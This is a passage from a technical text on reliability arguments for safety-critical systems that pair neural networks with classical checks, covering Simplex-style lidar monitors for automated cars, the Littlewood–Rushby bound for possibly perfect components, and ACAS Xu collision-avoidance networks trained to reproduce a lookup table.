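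AutomatedTrain also operates under much easier conditions than the freight train. According to Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain SystemComponents*, its two prototype trains run without passengers at no more than 40 km/h, on short trips such as those between a station and a siding. At the freight train's rate of braking, a train needs about 120 metres to stop from that speed, compared with 1.1 kilometres for the freight train, so it could stop in time even when fog limits visibility to 300 metres.

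## A hand-written lidar check beside a learned obstacle detector

The freight train's conventional channel and the neural network beside it both have to find every obstacle on the track. A classical component can instead have a smaller task, which is to check whether the learned detector has missed something solid ahead and, if so, apply the brakes. Engineers can prove more about a component with a smaller task. If they can make a good case that it never fails, they can also bound the pair's failure probability without assuming that the two components fail independently.

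### The Simplex pattern

The computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered this kind of pairing for control systems under the name Simplex. A capable but unverified controller runs the system, and a simple, verified controller takes over when the first one is about to do something unsafe. The takeover has to happen while the simple controller can still prevent an accident. A car that brakes at 7.5 m/s² needs about 51 metres to stop from 100 km/h, so taking over 20 metres before a wall is too late. Designers therefore define a set of safe states that the simple controller can always keep the system within, and they make it take over before the system leaves that set.

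A check on the controller's actions does not help if the vehicle has not detected the obstacle. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, including Sha, 2022) therefore applies the pattern to perception. It reviews four fatal crashes of cars under automated control that had published investigation reports. In three, the car did not detect a large object in its path: a truck, a crash attenuator and a white semi-trailer. In the fourth, the software kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and so disregarded her. Simply detecting that something solid was in the way would have been enough to remedy each of these failures.

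The monitor in Perception Simplex only detects obstacles and does not distinguish a pedestrian from a truck. It needs only the distance to an obstacle's nearest edge and the line on the road that the vehicle must not cross. If it underestimates the distance, the vehicle brakes too early, which is uncomfortable but does not cause it to hit the obstacle. Overestimates are dangerous, so the design has to limit them.

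The driving software is Baidu's Apollo 5.0, whose object detector uses neural networks. The monitor runs Depth Clustering, a geometric algorithm by Igor Bogoslavskyi and Cyrill Stachniss that finds obstacles in lidar data. Whenever either list of obstacles changes, the monitor compares the two. It applies the brakes only when the lidar algorithm has found an obstacle that the learned detector has not, and the vehicle could hit it before stopping.

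This rule protects only against missed obstacles. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a deer that jumps onto the road. The monitor brakes until the learned detector finds the deer, then releases the brakes, even if the car still hits it. Hitting the deer may be better than hitting another vehicle, but the monitor cannot compare the two outcomes. It also cannot help if the driving software detects an obstacle but plans a bad path around it.

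### Which obstacles the algorithm is certain to find

A rotating lidar has a vertical stack of lasers, so in each direction it measures a column of points, from the road near the vehicle up to whatever stands further away. Depth Clustering works up the column and calculates the slope from each point to the next. The slope is 0° on a flat road and 90° on a vertical wall. If the slope changes by more than 10° from one step to the next, the algorithm classifies that point and every point above it as part of an obstacle.

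Bansal and colleagues prove when the algorithm must detect an obstacle. Suppose two beams hit a vertical obstacle on flat ground. The slope goes from 0° to some intermediate value at the lower beam, then to 90° at the upper one. The two changes add up to 90°, so at least one is 45° or more, well above the 10° threshold. If only one beam hits the obstacle, the algorithm detects it only if the line from the last road point to that beam's point is steeper than 10°.

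The beam angles and the height of the sensor therefore determine how tall an obstacle must be, at each distance, for the algorithm to be certain to find it. For the roof lidar on the cars that recorded the Waymo Open Dataset, a public collection of driving data, the required obstacle height is below half a metre everywhere within the sensor's 75-metre range. Bansal and colleagues extend the proof to sloping surfaces, hills, small measurement errors, and obstacles with a gap underneath, such as cars. The proof depends on the following conditions.

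| Condition | Where it fails |
|---|---|
| Every beam that meets something solid returns a measurable signal | Fog, rain, smoke and dust; extremely reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces |
| At least one beam reaches the ground in front of the obstacle | Obstacles within 6.7 metres of the Waymo roof lidar |
| The obstacle is wide enough for a beam to hit it | Anything narrower than about 17 cm at 75 metres |
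| The obstacle's surface is steeper than the 10° threshold | Low ramps and wedges |

The proof also covers only the step that separates obstacles from the ground. The complete program then groups the points into objects and filters out noise, and an error in either step could discard an obstacle that the first step had found.

Knowing the detection distance makes it possible to calculate a safe speed. If the vehicle travels at speed v, reacts after a delay L and then brakes at a rate a, it covers vL + v²/(2a) before it stops. Setting this equal to the available distance D and solving for v gives

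v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL.

For their simulated car, Bansal and colleagues use a braking rate of 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 seconds and obtain 17.71 m/s, or about 64 km/h. Working backwards, this speed corresponds to a detection distance of only about 21 metres, although the simulated lidar has a range of 100 metres. Its 32 beams are so far apart that only within this distance is it certain to detect the back of a car, which they take to be 0.75 metres high. (The delay is optimistic, since they measured worst-case times of about 38 milliseconds for the lidar algorithm and 10 for the checks that follow. With the sum of the two, the limit is 17.4 m/s, so the error hardly matters.)

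Weather matters more. Bansal and colleagues' rule of thumb is that haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth. In haze the range would be 10 metres, for which the formula gives a speed limit of about 44 km/h. In dense fog the range would be one metre, but the lowest beam of the simulated lidar meets the road 3.9 metres away, so the guarantee does not hold at any speed. The vehicle must also be able to estimate its lidar's current range, a problem Bansal and colleagues leave to other work. The freight train has the same difficulty, because thin fog may shorten its cameras' range without being detected.

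The guarantee applies only to obstacles that are standing still or moving away, so it does not cover an oncoming car or a child who runs into the road.

### What the tests of Perception Simplex measured

Bansal and colleagues tested the lidar algorithm on 16 randomly chosen clear-weather scenes from the Waymo data. Of 98,224 labelled obstacles, 93,030 were far enough away to meet the condition about the ground, and 7,565 of those were on a possible collision course. An automatic comparison counted 7,402 as detected. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that the algorithm had missed none of them. In 153 cases the label was larger than the real object or in the wrong place, and in ten the algorithm had split one vehicle into two boxes.

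The same vehicles appear in frame after frame, so the 7,565 obstacles are not independent demands. If they were, the 3/n rule would put the miss rate below about 0.04%. If each of the 16 scenes counted as a single demand, the bound would rise to 17%. The right figure lies somewhere in between. The scenes also contained no bad weather, where the proof's most important condition fails. The learned detector did not run in this test, so the test gives no count of joint failures.

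A second experiment consisted of 2,400 runs in a driving simulator. The car approached a stationary vehicle at eight speeds and from ten distances, with ten runs of each combination in each of three configurations. In the first, Apollo drove alone. In the second, the car braked at full strength from the start, which is the best possible response. In the third, the researchers deleted the obstacle from the list that the learned detector sent to the monitor. At starting speeds below the calculated limit, the monitored car did exactly as well as the one that braked from the start. Above the limit, it collided more often.

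The experiment confirms that the monitor brakes in time when the lidar algorithm finds the obstacle. It doesn't measure how often both components miss the same obstacle, because the researchers chose when the learned detector failed and the obstacle was always a car parked in plain view. A real detector fails on demands that are hard for it, and some of those may be hard for the lidar too.

### A second component that may be perfect

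One could estimate the joint failure probability of such a pair as in the earlier cases, by measuring how often the monitor fails when the learned detector has failed. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) offers a different method for cases where the second component is very simple. The work began with the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, which has two systems that can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of software, which nobody could plausibly claim were free of faults, so it was required to fail on no more than one demand in a thousand. The secondary system is hard-wired and so much simpler that it might contain no design faults.

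Littlewood and Rushby call a component perfect if it will never fail in a way that matters for safety, however long it operates. Nobody can be certain that a component is perfect, so they assign a probability to its being perfect. If A is the complex component and B the simple one, pA is the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and pB is the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one possible demand.

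On any demand, A either fails or succeeds, and B is either perfect or imperfect. Three of the four combinations are harmless, because the system is safe whenever A succeeds or B is perfect. That leaves

P(system fails) = P(system fails, given that A fails and B is imperfect) × P(A fails and B is imperfect).

Nobody knows the first factor. An imperfect B might fail on one demand in a billion, or it might fail on exactly the demands that defeat A. Littlewood and Rushby make the most pessimistic assumption, that an imperfect B fails every time A does. The first factor is then 1, and

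P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = P(A fails, given that B is imperfect) × P(B is imperfect).

Whether B is imperfect was settled when its developers finished it. It is the same for every demand, so it reveals nothing about whether the next demand will be one on which A fails. The condition "given that B is imperfect" can therefore be dropped, which gives

P(system fails) ≤ pA × pB.

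Suppose a learned detector misses one obstacle in 10,000, and engineers put the probability of a fault in the lidar check at 1%. The bound is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶, or one missed obstacle in a million. This can be pictured as a hundred development projects that each produce such a check. Ninety-nine of the checks are perfect, so their vehicles never miss an obstacle. The remaining check is assumed to be useless, so its vehicles miss one obstacle in 10,000. The average over the hundred projects is one in a million.

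This resembles the multiplication that the programming experiments discredited, but the second number, pB, is the probability that B is imperfect, not its failure rate. If B were an ordinary detector that fails on 1% of demands, it would certainly be imperfect, so pB would be 1 and the bound would be no better than A's own 10⁻⁴. Reaching 10⁻⁶ would then require assuming that the failures are independent. A possibly perfect B needs no such assumption, because the pessimistic step already allows for the worst possible dependence between the failures. A neural network cannot take B's place, because its developers expect it to fail sometimes and the bound would again be no better than A's.

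A manufacturer installs the same check in every car, so its fleet does not get the average across the hundred projects. Over a million demands, the manufacturer has a 99% chance of no failures from this cause and a 1% chance of up to about a hundred.

### What the bound still needs

As evidence for a value of pB, Littlewood and Rushby would accept a formal specification, a machine-checked proof that the program meets it, and tests without a single failure. They consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible, but admit that nobody has experience assessing such probabilities. If a test during the final assessment reveals even one failure, the claim of perfection is lost, and they would have the developers replace the component instead of repairing it. Depth Clustering does not yet meet their standard of evidence because the proof leaves out part of the program.

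A pair can also fail because the same mistake affects both estimates. Nobody knows pA and pB exactly, so assessors multiply their estimates of them. Suppose an assessor sees a 1% chance that the developers misunderstood the requirements. If they did, A would miss one obstacle in 200, and B would have a 50% chance of being imperfect. Otherwise, A would miss about one in 20,000, and B would have about a 0.5% chance of being imperfect. Averaged over the two possibilities, the estimates are still 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻². But the average of the product is about 25 in a million, which is 25 times the product of the averages. This is Eckhardt and Lee's arithmetic, with possible states of the world in place of easy and hard demands.

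Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a probability C that something is wrong with both components at once. If so, they assume that A is certain to fail and B is certain to be imperfect. The bound becomes

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × pA × pB,

where pA and pB now apply only if there is no such common fault. They suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, in line with the British nuclear industry's recommended limit for claims about common causes. In the example this raises the bound from 1 to 11 in a million, and nearly all of it comes from C. Cutting the lidar check's probability of imperfection a hundredfold, from 1% to 0.01%, would only reduce the bound to about 10.

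They also report an alternative by Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo, who "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An engineer who is 95% confident that A fails on at most one demand in 10,000, and 90% confident that B's probability of imperfection is at most 1%, can be 85% confident that A and B fail together on at most one demand in a million. This holds however the two doubts are related, but it leaves 15% doubt, which is a lot. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) also regard the product bound as a solution for dependence between the failures, but not for dependence between an assessor's beliefs.

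Littlewood and Rushby argue that difficult demands don't make our beliefs about A and B depend on each other. A proof of B covers every demand, so seeing A fail more often on some demands should not weaken confidence in B. This argument is convincing for a program whose inputs are numbers, but less so for a lidar check, because a proof about the check assumes physical conditions such as clear air. If the learned detector keeps failing in fog, that is a reason to ask whether the proof's assumptions hold there.

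An incident in February 2005 shows what can happen when a monitor checks the wrong thing. An Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines because their feed tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that controlled fuel transfer between the tanks gave correct commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level and could have warned the crew, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored that device unless both fuel computers had failed, and it did not count this fault as a failure. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. Littlewood and Rushby think a monitor should have checked how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier.

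In May 1997, a monitor on an American Airlines A300 unnecessarily reset the pilots' instrument displays, which went blank while the pilots were trying to recover from a stall. The aircraft was rolling faster than 40 degrees per second, a rate the monitor was specified to treat as physically implausible and therefore as a sign of faulty data. The monitor had worked as specified. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that engineers should use reliability, rather than perfection, to measure how well a monitored property matches the real danger, because the match is better on some demands than on others.

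### Obstacles outside the proof

The lidar check's monitored property is "a solid obstacle of at least a certain height, under the conditions in the table". A collapsed section of road has no height, a person lying on the ground may be lower than the limit, and fog violates the conditions. By Littlewood and Rushby's definition, a check that fails on any of these demands is imperfect, and the bound then gives no benefit.

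The argument is still useful if one applies it only to demands within the proof's conditions and counts the others separately:

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails within the conditions) × pB + P(A fails outside them).

Here pB is the probability that B has a fault that shows up within its conditions. Suppose again that A misses 100 obstacles in a million, that pB is 1%, and that 5% of A's misses happen outside the conditions. The first term is 95 in a million × 0.01, or about 1 in a million, and the second is 5 in a million. Proving that the lidar program is correct can reduce only the first term, which is the smaller of the two.

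The 5% is a share of A's failures, not of all demands. Fog may be present for one obstacle in a hundred but for a third of those the learned detector misses. The second term would then be at least 33 in a million. The possibly-perfect argument removes the need to show independence within the proof's conditions, but engineers still have to measure how often A fails outside them. For that they again need demands in fog with known obstacles.

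The same reasoning works for false alarms, which matter because sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision. Littlewood and Rushby treat perfection against missed dangers and perfection against false alarms as separate claims, each with its own probability. Depth Clustering can support only the claim about missed dangers, because Bansal and colleagues saw it report obstacles that did not exist. In a simulation where the driving software worked correctly and the other vehicle stood in the next lane, these false reports led to some extra braking but changed the car's speed little.

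### Letting the check use the network's output

Perception Simplex often stops the vehicle unnecessarily because its monitor has no lane information. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) therefore passes information both ways between the learned detector and the lidar check.

The monitor sends the position of a missed obstacle to the driving software and requests a new plan. It accepts the plan only if it passes the safety check, and otherwise it brakes. If the check is sound and there is still time to brake, this adds no new way to fail, because the vehicle never carries out an unchecked plan.

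Passing information from the learned obstacle detector to the monitor is riskier than passing it the other way, because the monitor then relies on an unverified network. Bansal and colleagues draw the driving software as a graph, with arrows from each function to the functions that depend on it. A function's position relative to the detector in this graph determines whether the monitor may use that function's output.

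A function is *independent*, in their sense, if no chain of arrows connects it with the obstacle detector in either direction. Their example is lane detection. With lane information, the monitor can brake hard for an obstacle in the vehicle's own lane, only release the throttle for one in the next lane, and ignore those further away. The vehicle is still guaranteed to stay safe if the obstacle detector is the only function that fails, because the lane information is correct in every case that the guarantee covers.

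An *upstream* function supplies the obstacle detector with its input, such as a network that removes raindrop reflections from the lidar data. If this network removes a pedestrian by mistake, the learned detector misses her. In Perception Simplex, the monitor uses the raw data, so it would still find her. If the monitor also used the cleaned data, the same error would make it miss her too. Bansal and colleagues prove that making the monitor depend on an upstream function in this way breaks the guarantee, and they prohibit it.

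A *downstream* function, such as path planning, uses the obstacle detector's results. If the monitor relied on such a function, a missed obstacle could distort the plan, and the distorted plan could cause the monitor to miss the obstacle too. Bansal and colleagues also exclude these connections, but their reason is that the connections would create loops, which their analysis does not cover.

The guarantee no longer helps if lane detection and obstacle detection fail together. Let f₁ be the probability that wrong lanes cause an accident, f₂ the probability that an unchecked missed obstacle does, and f₃ the probability that wrong lanes mislead the monitor. When both functions have failed, the probability of an accident is

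- f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ with no monitor,
- f₁ with Perception Simplex,
- f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with Synergistic Simplex.

Whether the added risk is marginal, as Bansal and colleagues describe it, depends on the values of f₁, f₂ and f₃. If f₁ is 0.2, f₂ is 0.9 and f₃ is 0.5, the three results are 92%, 20% and 56%. Neither design guarantees safety in this case, as they point out, but the added risk of an accident still matters.

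How much this matters depends on how often the two functions fail together. The graph's definition of "independent" rules out a chain of arrows from one function to the other but allows both to depend on the same source, so their failures may be statistically dependent. In the test vehicle, one network produced both the lanes and the obstacles from the same camera and lidar data. If each is wrong on one demand in a thousand and the failures are statistically independent, both are wrong on one demand in a million. But if low sun dazzles the camera, so that the lanes are also wrong on a fifth of the demands where the network misses an obstacle, both are wrong on 200 in a million, and the proof, though still valid, covers fewer of the dangerous cases.

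The experiments did not examine this. Bansal and colleagues assumed that the lanes were always correct, no sensor failed and all obstacles stood still. They again made the driving software miss the obstacle on purpose. Each design drove ten times towards an obstacle in its own lane and ten times past one in the next lane.

| Design | Collisions, obstacle in own lane | Routes completed, obstacle in next lane |
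|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex, with lane information | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The gain in usefulness is large. A vehicle that gets past a parked car once in ten attempts is hardly fit for city driving, and its operator would be tempted to switch the monitor off. In a separate simulator, the link that triggers a new plan let the vehicle complete 29 of 39 routes with an obstacle in its lane. The two links have not yet run together in one vehicle, because the network in the first experiment cannot accept outside constraints on its plans.

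### Retraining the learned detector

When a monitor is in place, improving the learned detector may not make the vehicle safer by the same factor, though developers usually expect it to. The monitor already prevents accidents from some of the detector's failures, so removing those failures gains little. Safety depends mainly on how many failures the monitor does not catch.

The following invented figures are for 100,000 obstacles. The lidar check is the same throughout.

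| | Before retraining | After, old failures removed | After, with five new failures too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed by the learned detector | 100 | 20 | 25 |
| Caught by the monitor | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| Missed by both | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| Share that the monitor catches | 90% | 50% | 40% |

In the middle column, the detector has become five times better, but the vehicle is no safer. In the last column, the detector is four times better than it was at first, yet the vehicle misses 50% more obstacles. In both cases, the retraining removed mostly failures that the monitor could catch, so these results don't indicate a fault in the monitor.

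Retraining probably has this effect because of how developers collect examples of the detector's mistakes. The easiest ones to collect are those where the monitor intervened, since the vehicle records each intervention. An obstacle that both components miss may go unrecorded unless the vehicle hits it. Training on the monitor's interventions therefore teaches the network to handle what the lidar check already handles. Retraining can also introduce new failures. When the TIGARS project retrained its network for computer traffic, nearly half of the remaining errors were new.

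Even a perfect lidar check does not remove the problem. In the earlier calculation, A missed 95 obstacles in a million within the proof's conditions and 5 outside them, which gave a bound of about 6 in a million. Suppose that retraining on clear-weather data cuts the 95 to 19 and leaves the 5 unchanged. A now misses about a quarter as many obstacles as before, but the bound falls only to 5.2 in a million. The share of its misses outside the conditions has risen from 5% to 21%. An engineer who kept using the old 5% would calculate a bound of 1.4 in a million, which is too low by a factor of nearly four.

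The proof about the lidar program remains valid after the network is retrained, because the program's code has not changed, but any figure for how well it covers the network's failures is out of date. Developers have to measure how differently the two components fail again for each new version of the network. They should compare the number of obstacles that both components miss, since the detector's accuracy and the share of its failures that the monitor catches can both mislead. In Synergistic Simplex, retraining can also change the monitor's behaviour directly, because the monitor gets its lanes from the same network.

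Safety arguments often treat monitors and system changes separately. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote a set of argument templates for Dstl, the British defence research laboratory, with one template for a monitor beside a learned component and another for changes to the system over time. A retrained detector with a lidar check needs both templates, and the claim about the monitor has to specify which version of the network it applies to.

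Each improvement to the detector also increases the number of demands needed for the next measurement. Showing with 95% confidence that the monitor catches at least 90% of the detector's misses requires 29 misses. Collecting them takes about 29,000 demands if the detector misses one obstacle in 1,000, and about 116,000 if retraining cuts that rate to one in 4,000.

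## A neural network trained to copy a collision-avoidance table

The lidar check and the network beside it have separate origins, one in a geometric argument and the other in labelled driving data. In ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, the classical component is a large table of numbers, and engineers trained the learned component, a set of neural networks, to reproduce that table. The two share no code and compute their answers in quite different ways, but the training targets included the table's mistakes.

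### The table and the 45 networks

About once a second, ACAS Xu gives a drone one of five horizontal advisories: clear of conflict (no manoeuvre needed), or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The choice depends on seven variables: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

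Engineers compute the table before any flight. They model encounters as a Markov decision process, which gives the probability of each next state after each action, and assign penalties to collisions and unnecessary alerts. An optimisation then calculates a score for every action in every state. In flight, the drone looks up the state nearest to its own and takes the action with the best score.

*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes a table with 120 million states and five scores for each. The table occupies more than 2 GB, even after engineers thinned it by a factor of 180. Certified aircraft computers cannot hold that much, and Julian and colleagues considered a target of 120 MB small enough.

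The first design was a single 2.4 MB network, which chose the same advisory as the table in 98% of states but took fifty times as long to run. The second design replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of the vertical time. Each network takes the other five variables as inputs and produces five scores. In the version most researchers use, each network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons, and all 45 together also need about 2.4 MB.

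In ten million simulated encounters, the probability of a near mid-air collision was 1.45 in 10,000 with the final networks and 1.47 in 10,000 with the table, a difference that could be due to chance.

An average can hide poor agreement where it matters most. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) compared five of the 45 networks with the tables. The networks matched 92% to 99% of the entries for "clear of conflict", but only 57% to 70% of those for a turn. Julian and colleagues had reported 90% to 94% for turns with their single large network. Part of the gap may come from differences between the tables. Boniol and colleagues' tables have about 450 million states in total, nearly four times as many as the 2018 table, so the networks may have been trained on an earlier version.

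### Letting the table take over

Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, proposed a hybrid that keeps the networks and adds only the parts of the table that the networks have not been shown to match. They divide the input space into boxes whose corners are grid points of the table. For each box, a verification program calculates which advisories the network could give anywhere inside it. The network passes if the table also gives each of those advisories in that box. If it fails or the program cannot decide, the box and its table entries go into a "safety net".

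Their demonstration fixed both speeds and set the vertical time to zero, which left 304,000 boxes. A fast, approximate program took about a quarter of an hour to check them, and slower, more exact ones then needed two to three days for the boxes it had left undecided. With varying speeds there would be about 37 million boxes. (Damour and colleagues put the 45 networks at 150 MB, but a presentation by one of them, Pagetti (2023), gives 3 MB, close to the other published figures.)

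In flight, a check module finds the box that contains the current state. If that box is in the safety net, the drone uses the table entry. Otherwise, it runs the network. Unlike a Simplex monitor, the module never examines the network's output, because the engineers have looked for the network's errors in advance.

The design catches departures from the table, whether they come from too little training, too small a network or odd behaviour between grid points. In about 13% of boxes, the table gives more than one advisory, and the network may give any of them. The module would not detect a fault that arises later, such as a corrupted weight in memory, because nothing compares the two outputs in flight.

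The design also does not catch errors in the table, and Damour and colleagues do not claim that it does. They treat the table as the requirement because it is part of a standard that the authorities have recognised. Their safety argument lists the possible objection that standardised data may not be sufficient evidence. It would be a mistake to count the network and the table as two dissimilar channels that protect against each other's errors.

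### What the table and the networks have in common

The table depends on assumptions that its designers made before they computed any scores. In *Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aircraft using Markov Decision Processes*, Temizer, Kochenderfer and colleagues generate avoidance logic from models of the aircraft's dynamics, the sensors' performance and the intruder's behaviour. *Robustness of optimized collision avoidance logic to modeling errors* (2010) adds the cost function to these inputs and warns that the model of aircraft behaviour may not adequately represent the real world.

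Earlier avoidance logic for crewed aircraft assumed that pilots respond to every alert in the same predictable way. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer point out in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* that safety can suffer when they do not. Perotto (2024) criticises ACAS Xu in *Using Deep RL to Improve the ACAS-Xu Policy* for considering only one intruder at a time, although a drone may meet several.

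The networks' training labels are scores computed from these assumptions, so the networks inherit every assumption. The table and the networks also share the same inputs in flight. If the sensors report the intruder's speed wrongly, both give an answer for the same wrong state.

### An intruder that turns more often than expected

In this invented example, the two aircraft will miss each other if both fly straight, and the drone has one last chance to turn away. The designers assume that the intruder turns towards the drone in one of 1,000 such encounters, and that this causes a collision unless the drone has turned. They assign a penalty of 500 to a collision and 1 to a turn by the drone. Flying straight then has an expected penalty of 500 × 0.001 = 0.5, which is less than 1, so the best advisory is "clear of conflict". But the real intruders turn towards the drone in one of 100 encounters,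 because they include survey aircraft that fly back and forth. The true expected penalty for flying straight is therefore 500 × 0.01 = 5, and the drone should turn.

| | Cost of flying straight | Cost of turning | Advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real encounters | 5 | 1 | Turn |
| Table | 0.5 | 1 | Clear of conflict |
| Training label | 0.5 | 1 | Clear of conflict |
| Network's output | 0.48 | 1.03 | Clear of conflict |

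The network and the table agree perfectly on the advisory. The hybrid's check also passes for this box if the network gives the same advisory throughout it. Yet 10,000 such encounters would lead to about 100 collisions instead of the 10 the designers expected, and neither component would prevent any of them. Further training would only bring the network's 0.48 closer to the table's 0.5. Correcting the intruder model would not be enough if the cost function were also wrong. For example, if the designers had set the cost of a turn at 6, the corrected table would still give "clear of conflict" as its advisory.

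More generally, whenever the table is wrong and the network agrees with it, the network is wrong too. It follows that

P(both wrong) ≥ P(table wrong) − P(they disagree).

The more faithfully a network copies the table, the less it can protect against the table's errors. For example, if the table gives wrong advice in 1% of encounters and the network disagrees with it in 0.35%, both are wrong in at least 0.65%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 0.01%.

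If the network turned in the example through some accident of training, it would be right, but the comparison would count the turn as an error and the hybrid would replace it with the table's entry. Something similar may happen in practice. Julian and colleagues show two simulated encounters in which the network avoided a near mid-air collision and the table did not. In one, the network alerted seven seconds earlier. They attribute such cases to the network's smoother transitions between grid points. A hybrid that forces the network to match the table could bring those near collisions back.

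### Recent checks on the networks and the tables

In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) built hybrids for simplified, open-source versions of the horizontal system and its vertical counterpart. They ran the networks at every grid point and stored each mismatch in a lookup table. The networks matched 99.65% of the horizontal points and 97.77% of the vertical ones, and the lookup table corrected the rest. In flight, the system rounds each state to the nearest grid point, so the guarantee of full agreement applies to the rounded states.

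Christensen and colleagues argue that this design satisfies several objectives in the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA)'s draft guidance on machine learning, including those for generalisation and for verification against requirements. They treat the collision-avoidance table as the "ground truth", and note that even their worst network would meet the objectives because the lookup table corrects all of its errors. Meeting the objectives this way is therefore evidence that the system agrees with the collision-avoidance table, and the system's advice is only as safe as that table's.

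The hybrids need 4.76 and 222.83 MiB, which Christensen and colleagues compare with at least 4 GiB for the real system's tables. This comparison favors the hybrids, because the simplified systems have far fewer states than the real one. A plain list of the simplified systems' advisories, at one byte per grid point, would take only about 2 and 35 MiB.

Boniol and colleagues convert each table into a binary decision diagram instead of training a network. The diagram is a graph of yes-or-no questions about the state, with identical branches merged. It reduces a table of 944 MB to less than 3 MB and reproduces every advisory exactly, but it does not keep the scores, which the system needs to take several intruders into account. Because the copy is exact, there are no copying errors to catch, but the diagram still has all of the table's own errors.

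Boniol and colleagues also used the diagrams to test the tables against ten properties that other researchers had written for the networks. One property is that the drone must turn if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. These properties are still a standard test for verification programs, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) made 186 problems out of them. Researchers had proved several of the properties for some of the networks, yet four of the ten fail on at least one of the five tables. Either those tables contain errors or the properties are too strict. To find out which, someone has to examine the states where the properties fail. Boniol and colleagues ask whether the tables or properties like these should be treated as the truth about the system.

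Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, judged the networks by whether the aircraft come too close, a criterion that doesn't depend on the table's scores. They worked backwards from near collisions to see whether the networks' advice could lead to them. They assumed easy conditions, with perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder that flies straight. The search usually found a near collision within a minute. In one, the drone was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the network turned it back.

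Bak and Tran tested only the networks, so their results do not show which near collisions the table would also have caused. Two of their cases suggest different causes. In one, a slow drone turns as soon as a fast intruder comes within the system's range of about 60,000 feet, but still cannot get away. The table probably has the same problem, because its designers chose the range. In the other, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near collision, just as the angle to the intruder jumps from −180° to 180°. Bak and Tran suspect that the jump caused the network to give the wrong advisory, which would make this a copying error. Replaying both encounters with the table would show whether the drone still comes too close. A hybrid can help in any encounter where the table keeps the drone clear. Otherwise, the error arose before the network was trained.

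### Tracing labels and test answers to their source

Other learned components also get their labels from a classical algorithm. Ducoffe (2022) presents an Airbus example in which a small network learns to estimate landing distance from a reference model, and engineers check that it never estimates a shorter distance than the reference model does. If the reference model greatly underestimated landing distance on wet runways, the network could pass this check and still underestimate it.

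A developer might likewise use a lidar algorithm to label camera images. If the algorithm misses an occasional obstacle at random, the camera network may still learn to recognise such obstacles from the many correct labels. But if the algorithm misses every low, dark object, the network learns to treat these objects as part of the road. Installing the same algorithm beside the network as a safety check would then add little protection against them, even though the two use different sensors. The same problem arises when one simulator generates both the training and test scenes, because the test cannot reveal what the simulator leaves out.

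An assessor should therefore trace each component's requirements, training labels and test oracle (whatever supplies the right answers in a test) back to their sources before counting differences in code. If any two of these share a source, an error in that source, or in anything upstream of it, can affect both components or go undetected by the test. In aviation guidance, "functional independence" means a difference that begins with the requirements. For ACAS Xu, the sources of the right answers are as follows.

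| Test of the networks | Source of the right answer | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the table | The table | Every error in the table |
| The ten properties | Engineers' expectations | Dangerous states that no property covers |
| Bak and Tran's search | Distance between the aircraft | Intruders that turn, sensor errors, late responses |
| Julian and colleagues' simulations | Distance between the aircraft | Encounters that the simulation leaves out or makes too rare |

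Bak and Tran's criterion is independent of the table, but their search would not reveal the wrong assumption in the invented example because their intruders fly straight. The simulations would reveal it only if the simulated intruders turned as often as real ones. Encounter models can also share an origin. The *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report*, on the version for crewed aircraft, used encounters from a European model adapted from an American one. The adaptation drew on more than 12 million flight hours of European data, so the European model is more than a copy, but an assessor should still ask which assumptions it kept from the original.

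Perotto suggests returning to the underlying problem and learning a new policy for several intruders, instead of compressing the standard table. The new network would then not be derived from the table, but it would still share the table's intruder model if the developers trained it in a simulator based on that model.

Testing a shared assumption requires evidence from outside the designs that share it. In the example, the intruder would turn towards the drone in about ten of a thousand relevant recorded encounters, whereas the designers expected it to do so in one. Comparing the network with the table at all 120 million states would not show how often intruders turn.

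## Cars that run a learned and a classical driving system in parallel

The new Mercedes-Benz CLA has two driving stacks, each a whole chain of programs from sensor data to driving commands. An "end-to-end" neural network does the normal driving, and a "classical safety stack" adds redundancy and guardrails. NVIDIA, which supplies the software, calls this a dual-stack architecture. Unlike the ACAS Xu networks, which got their behaviour from a table, the CLA's network did not get its behaviour from the classical stack. But the two stacks share one car and its sensors.

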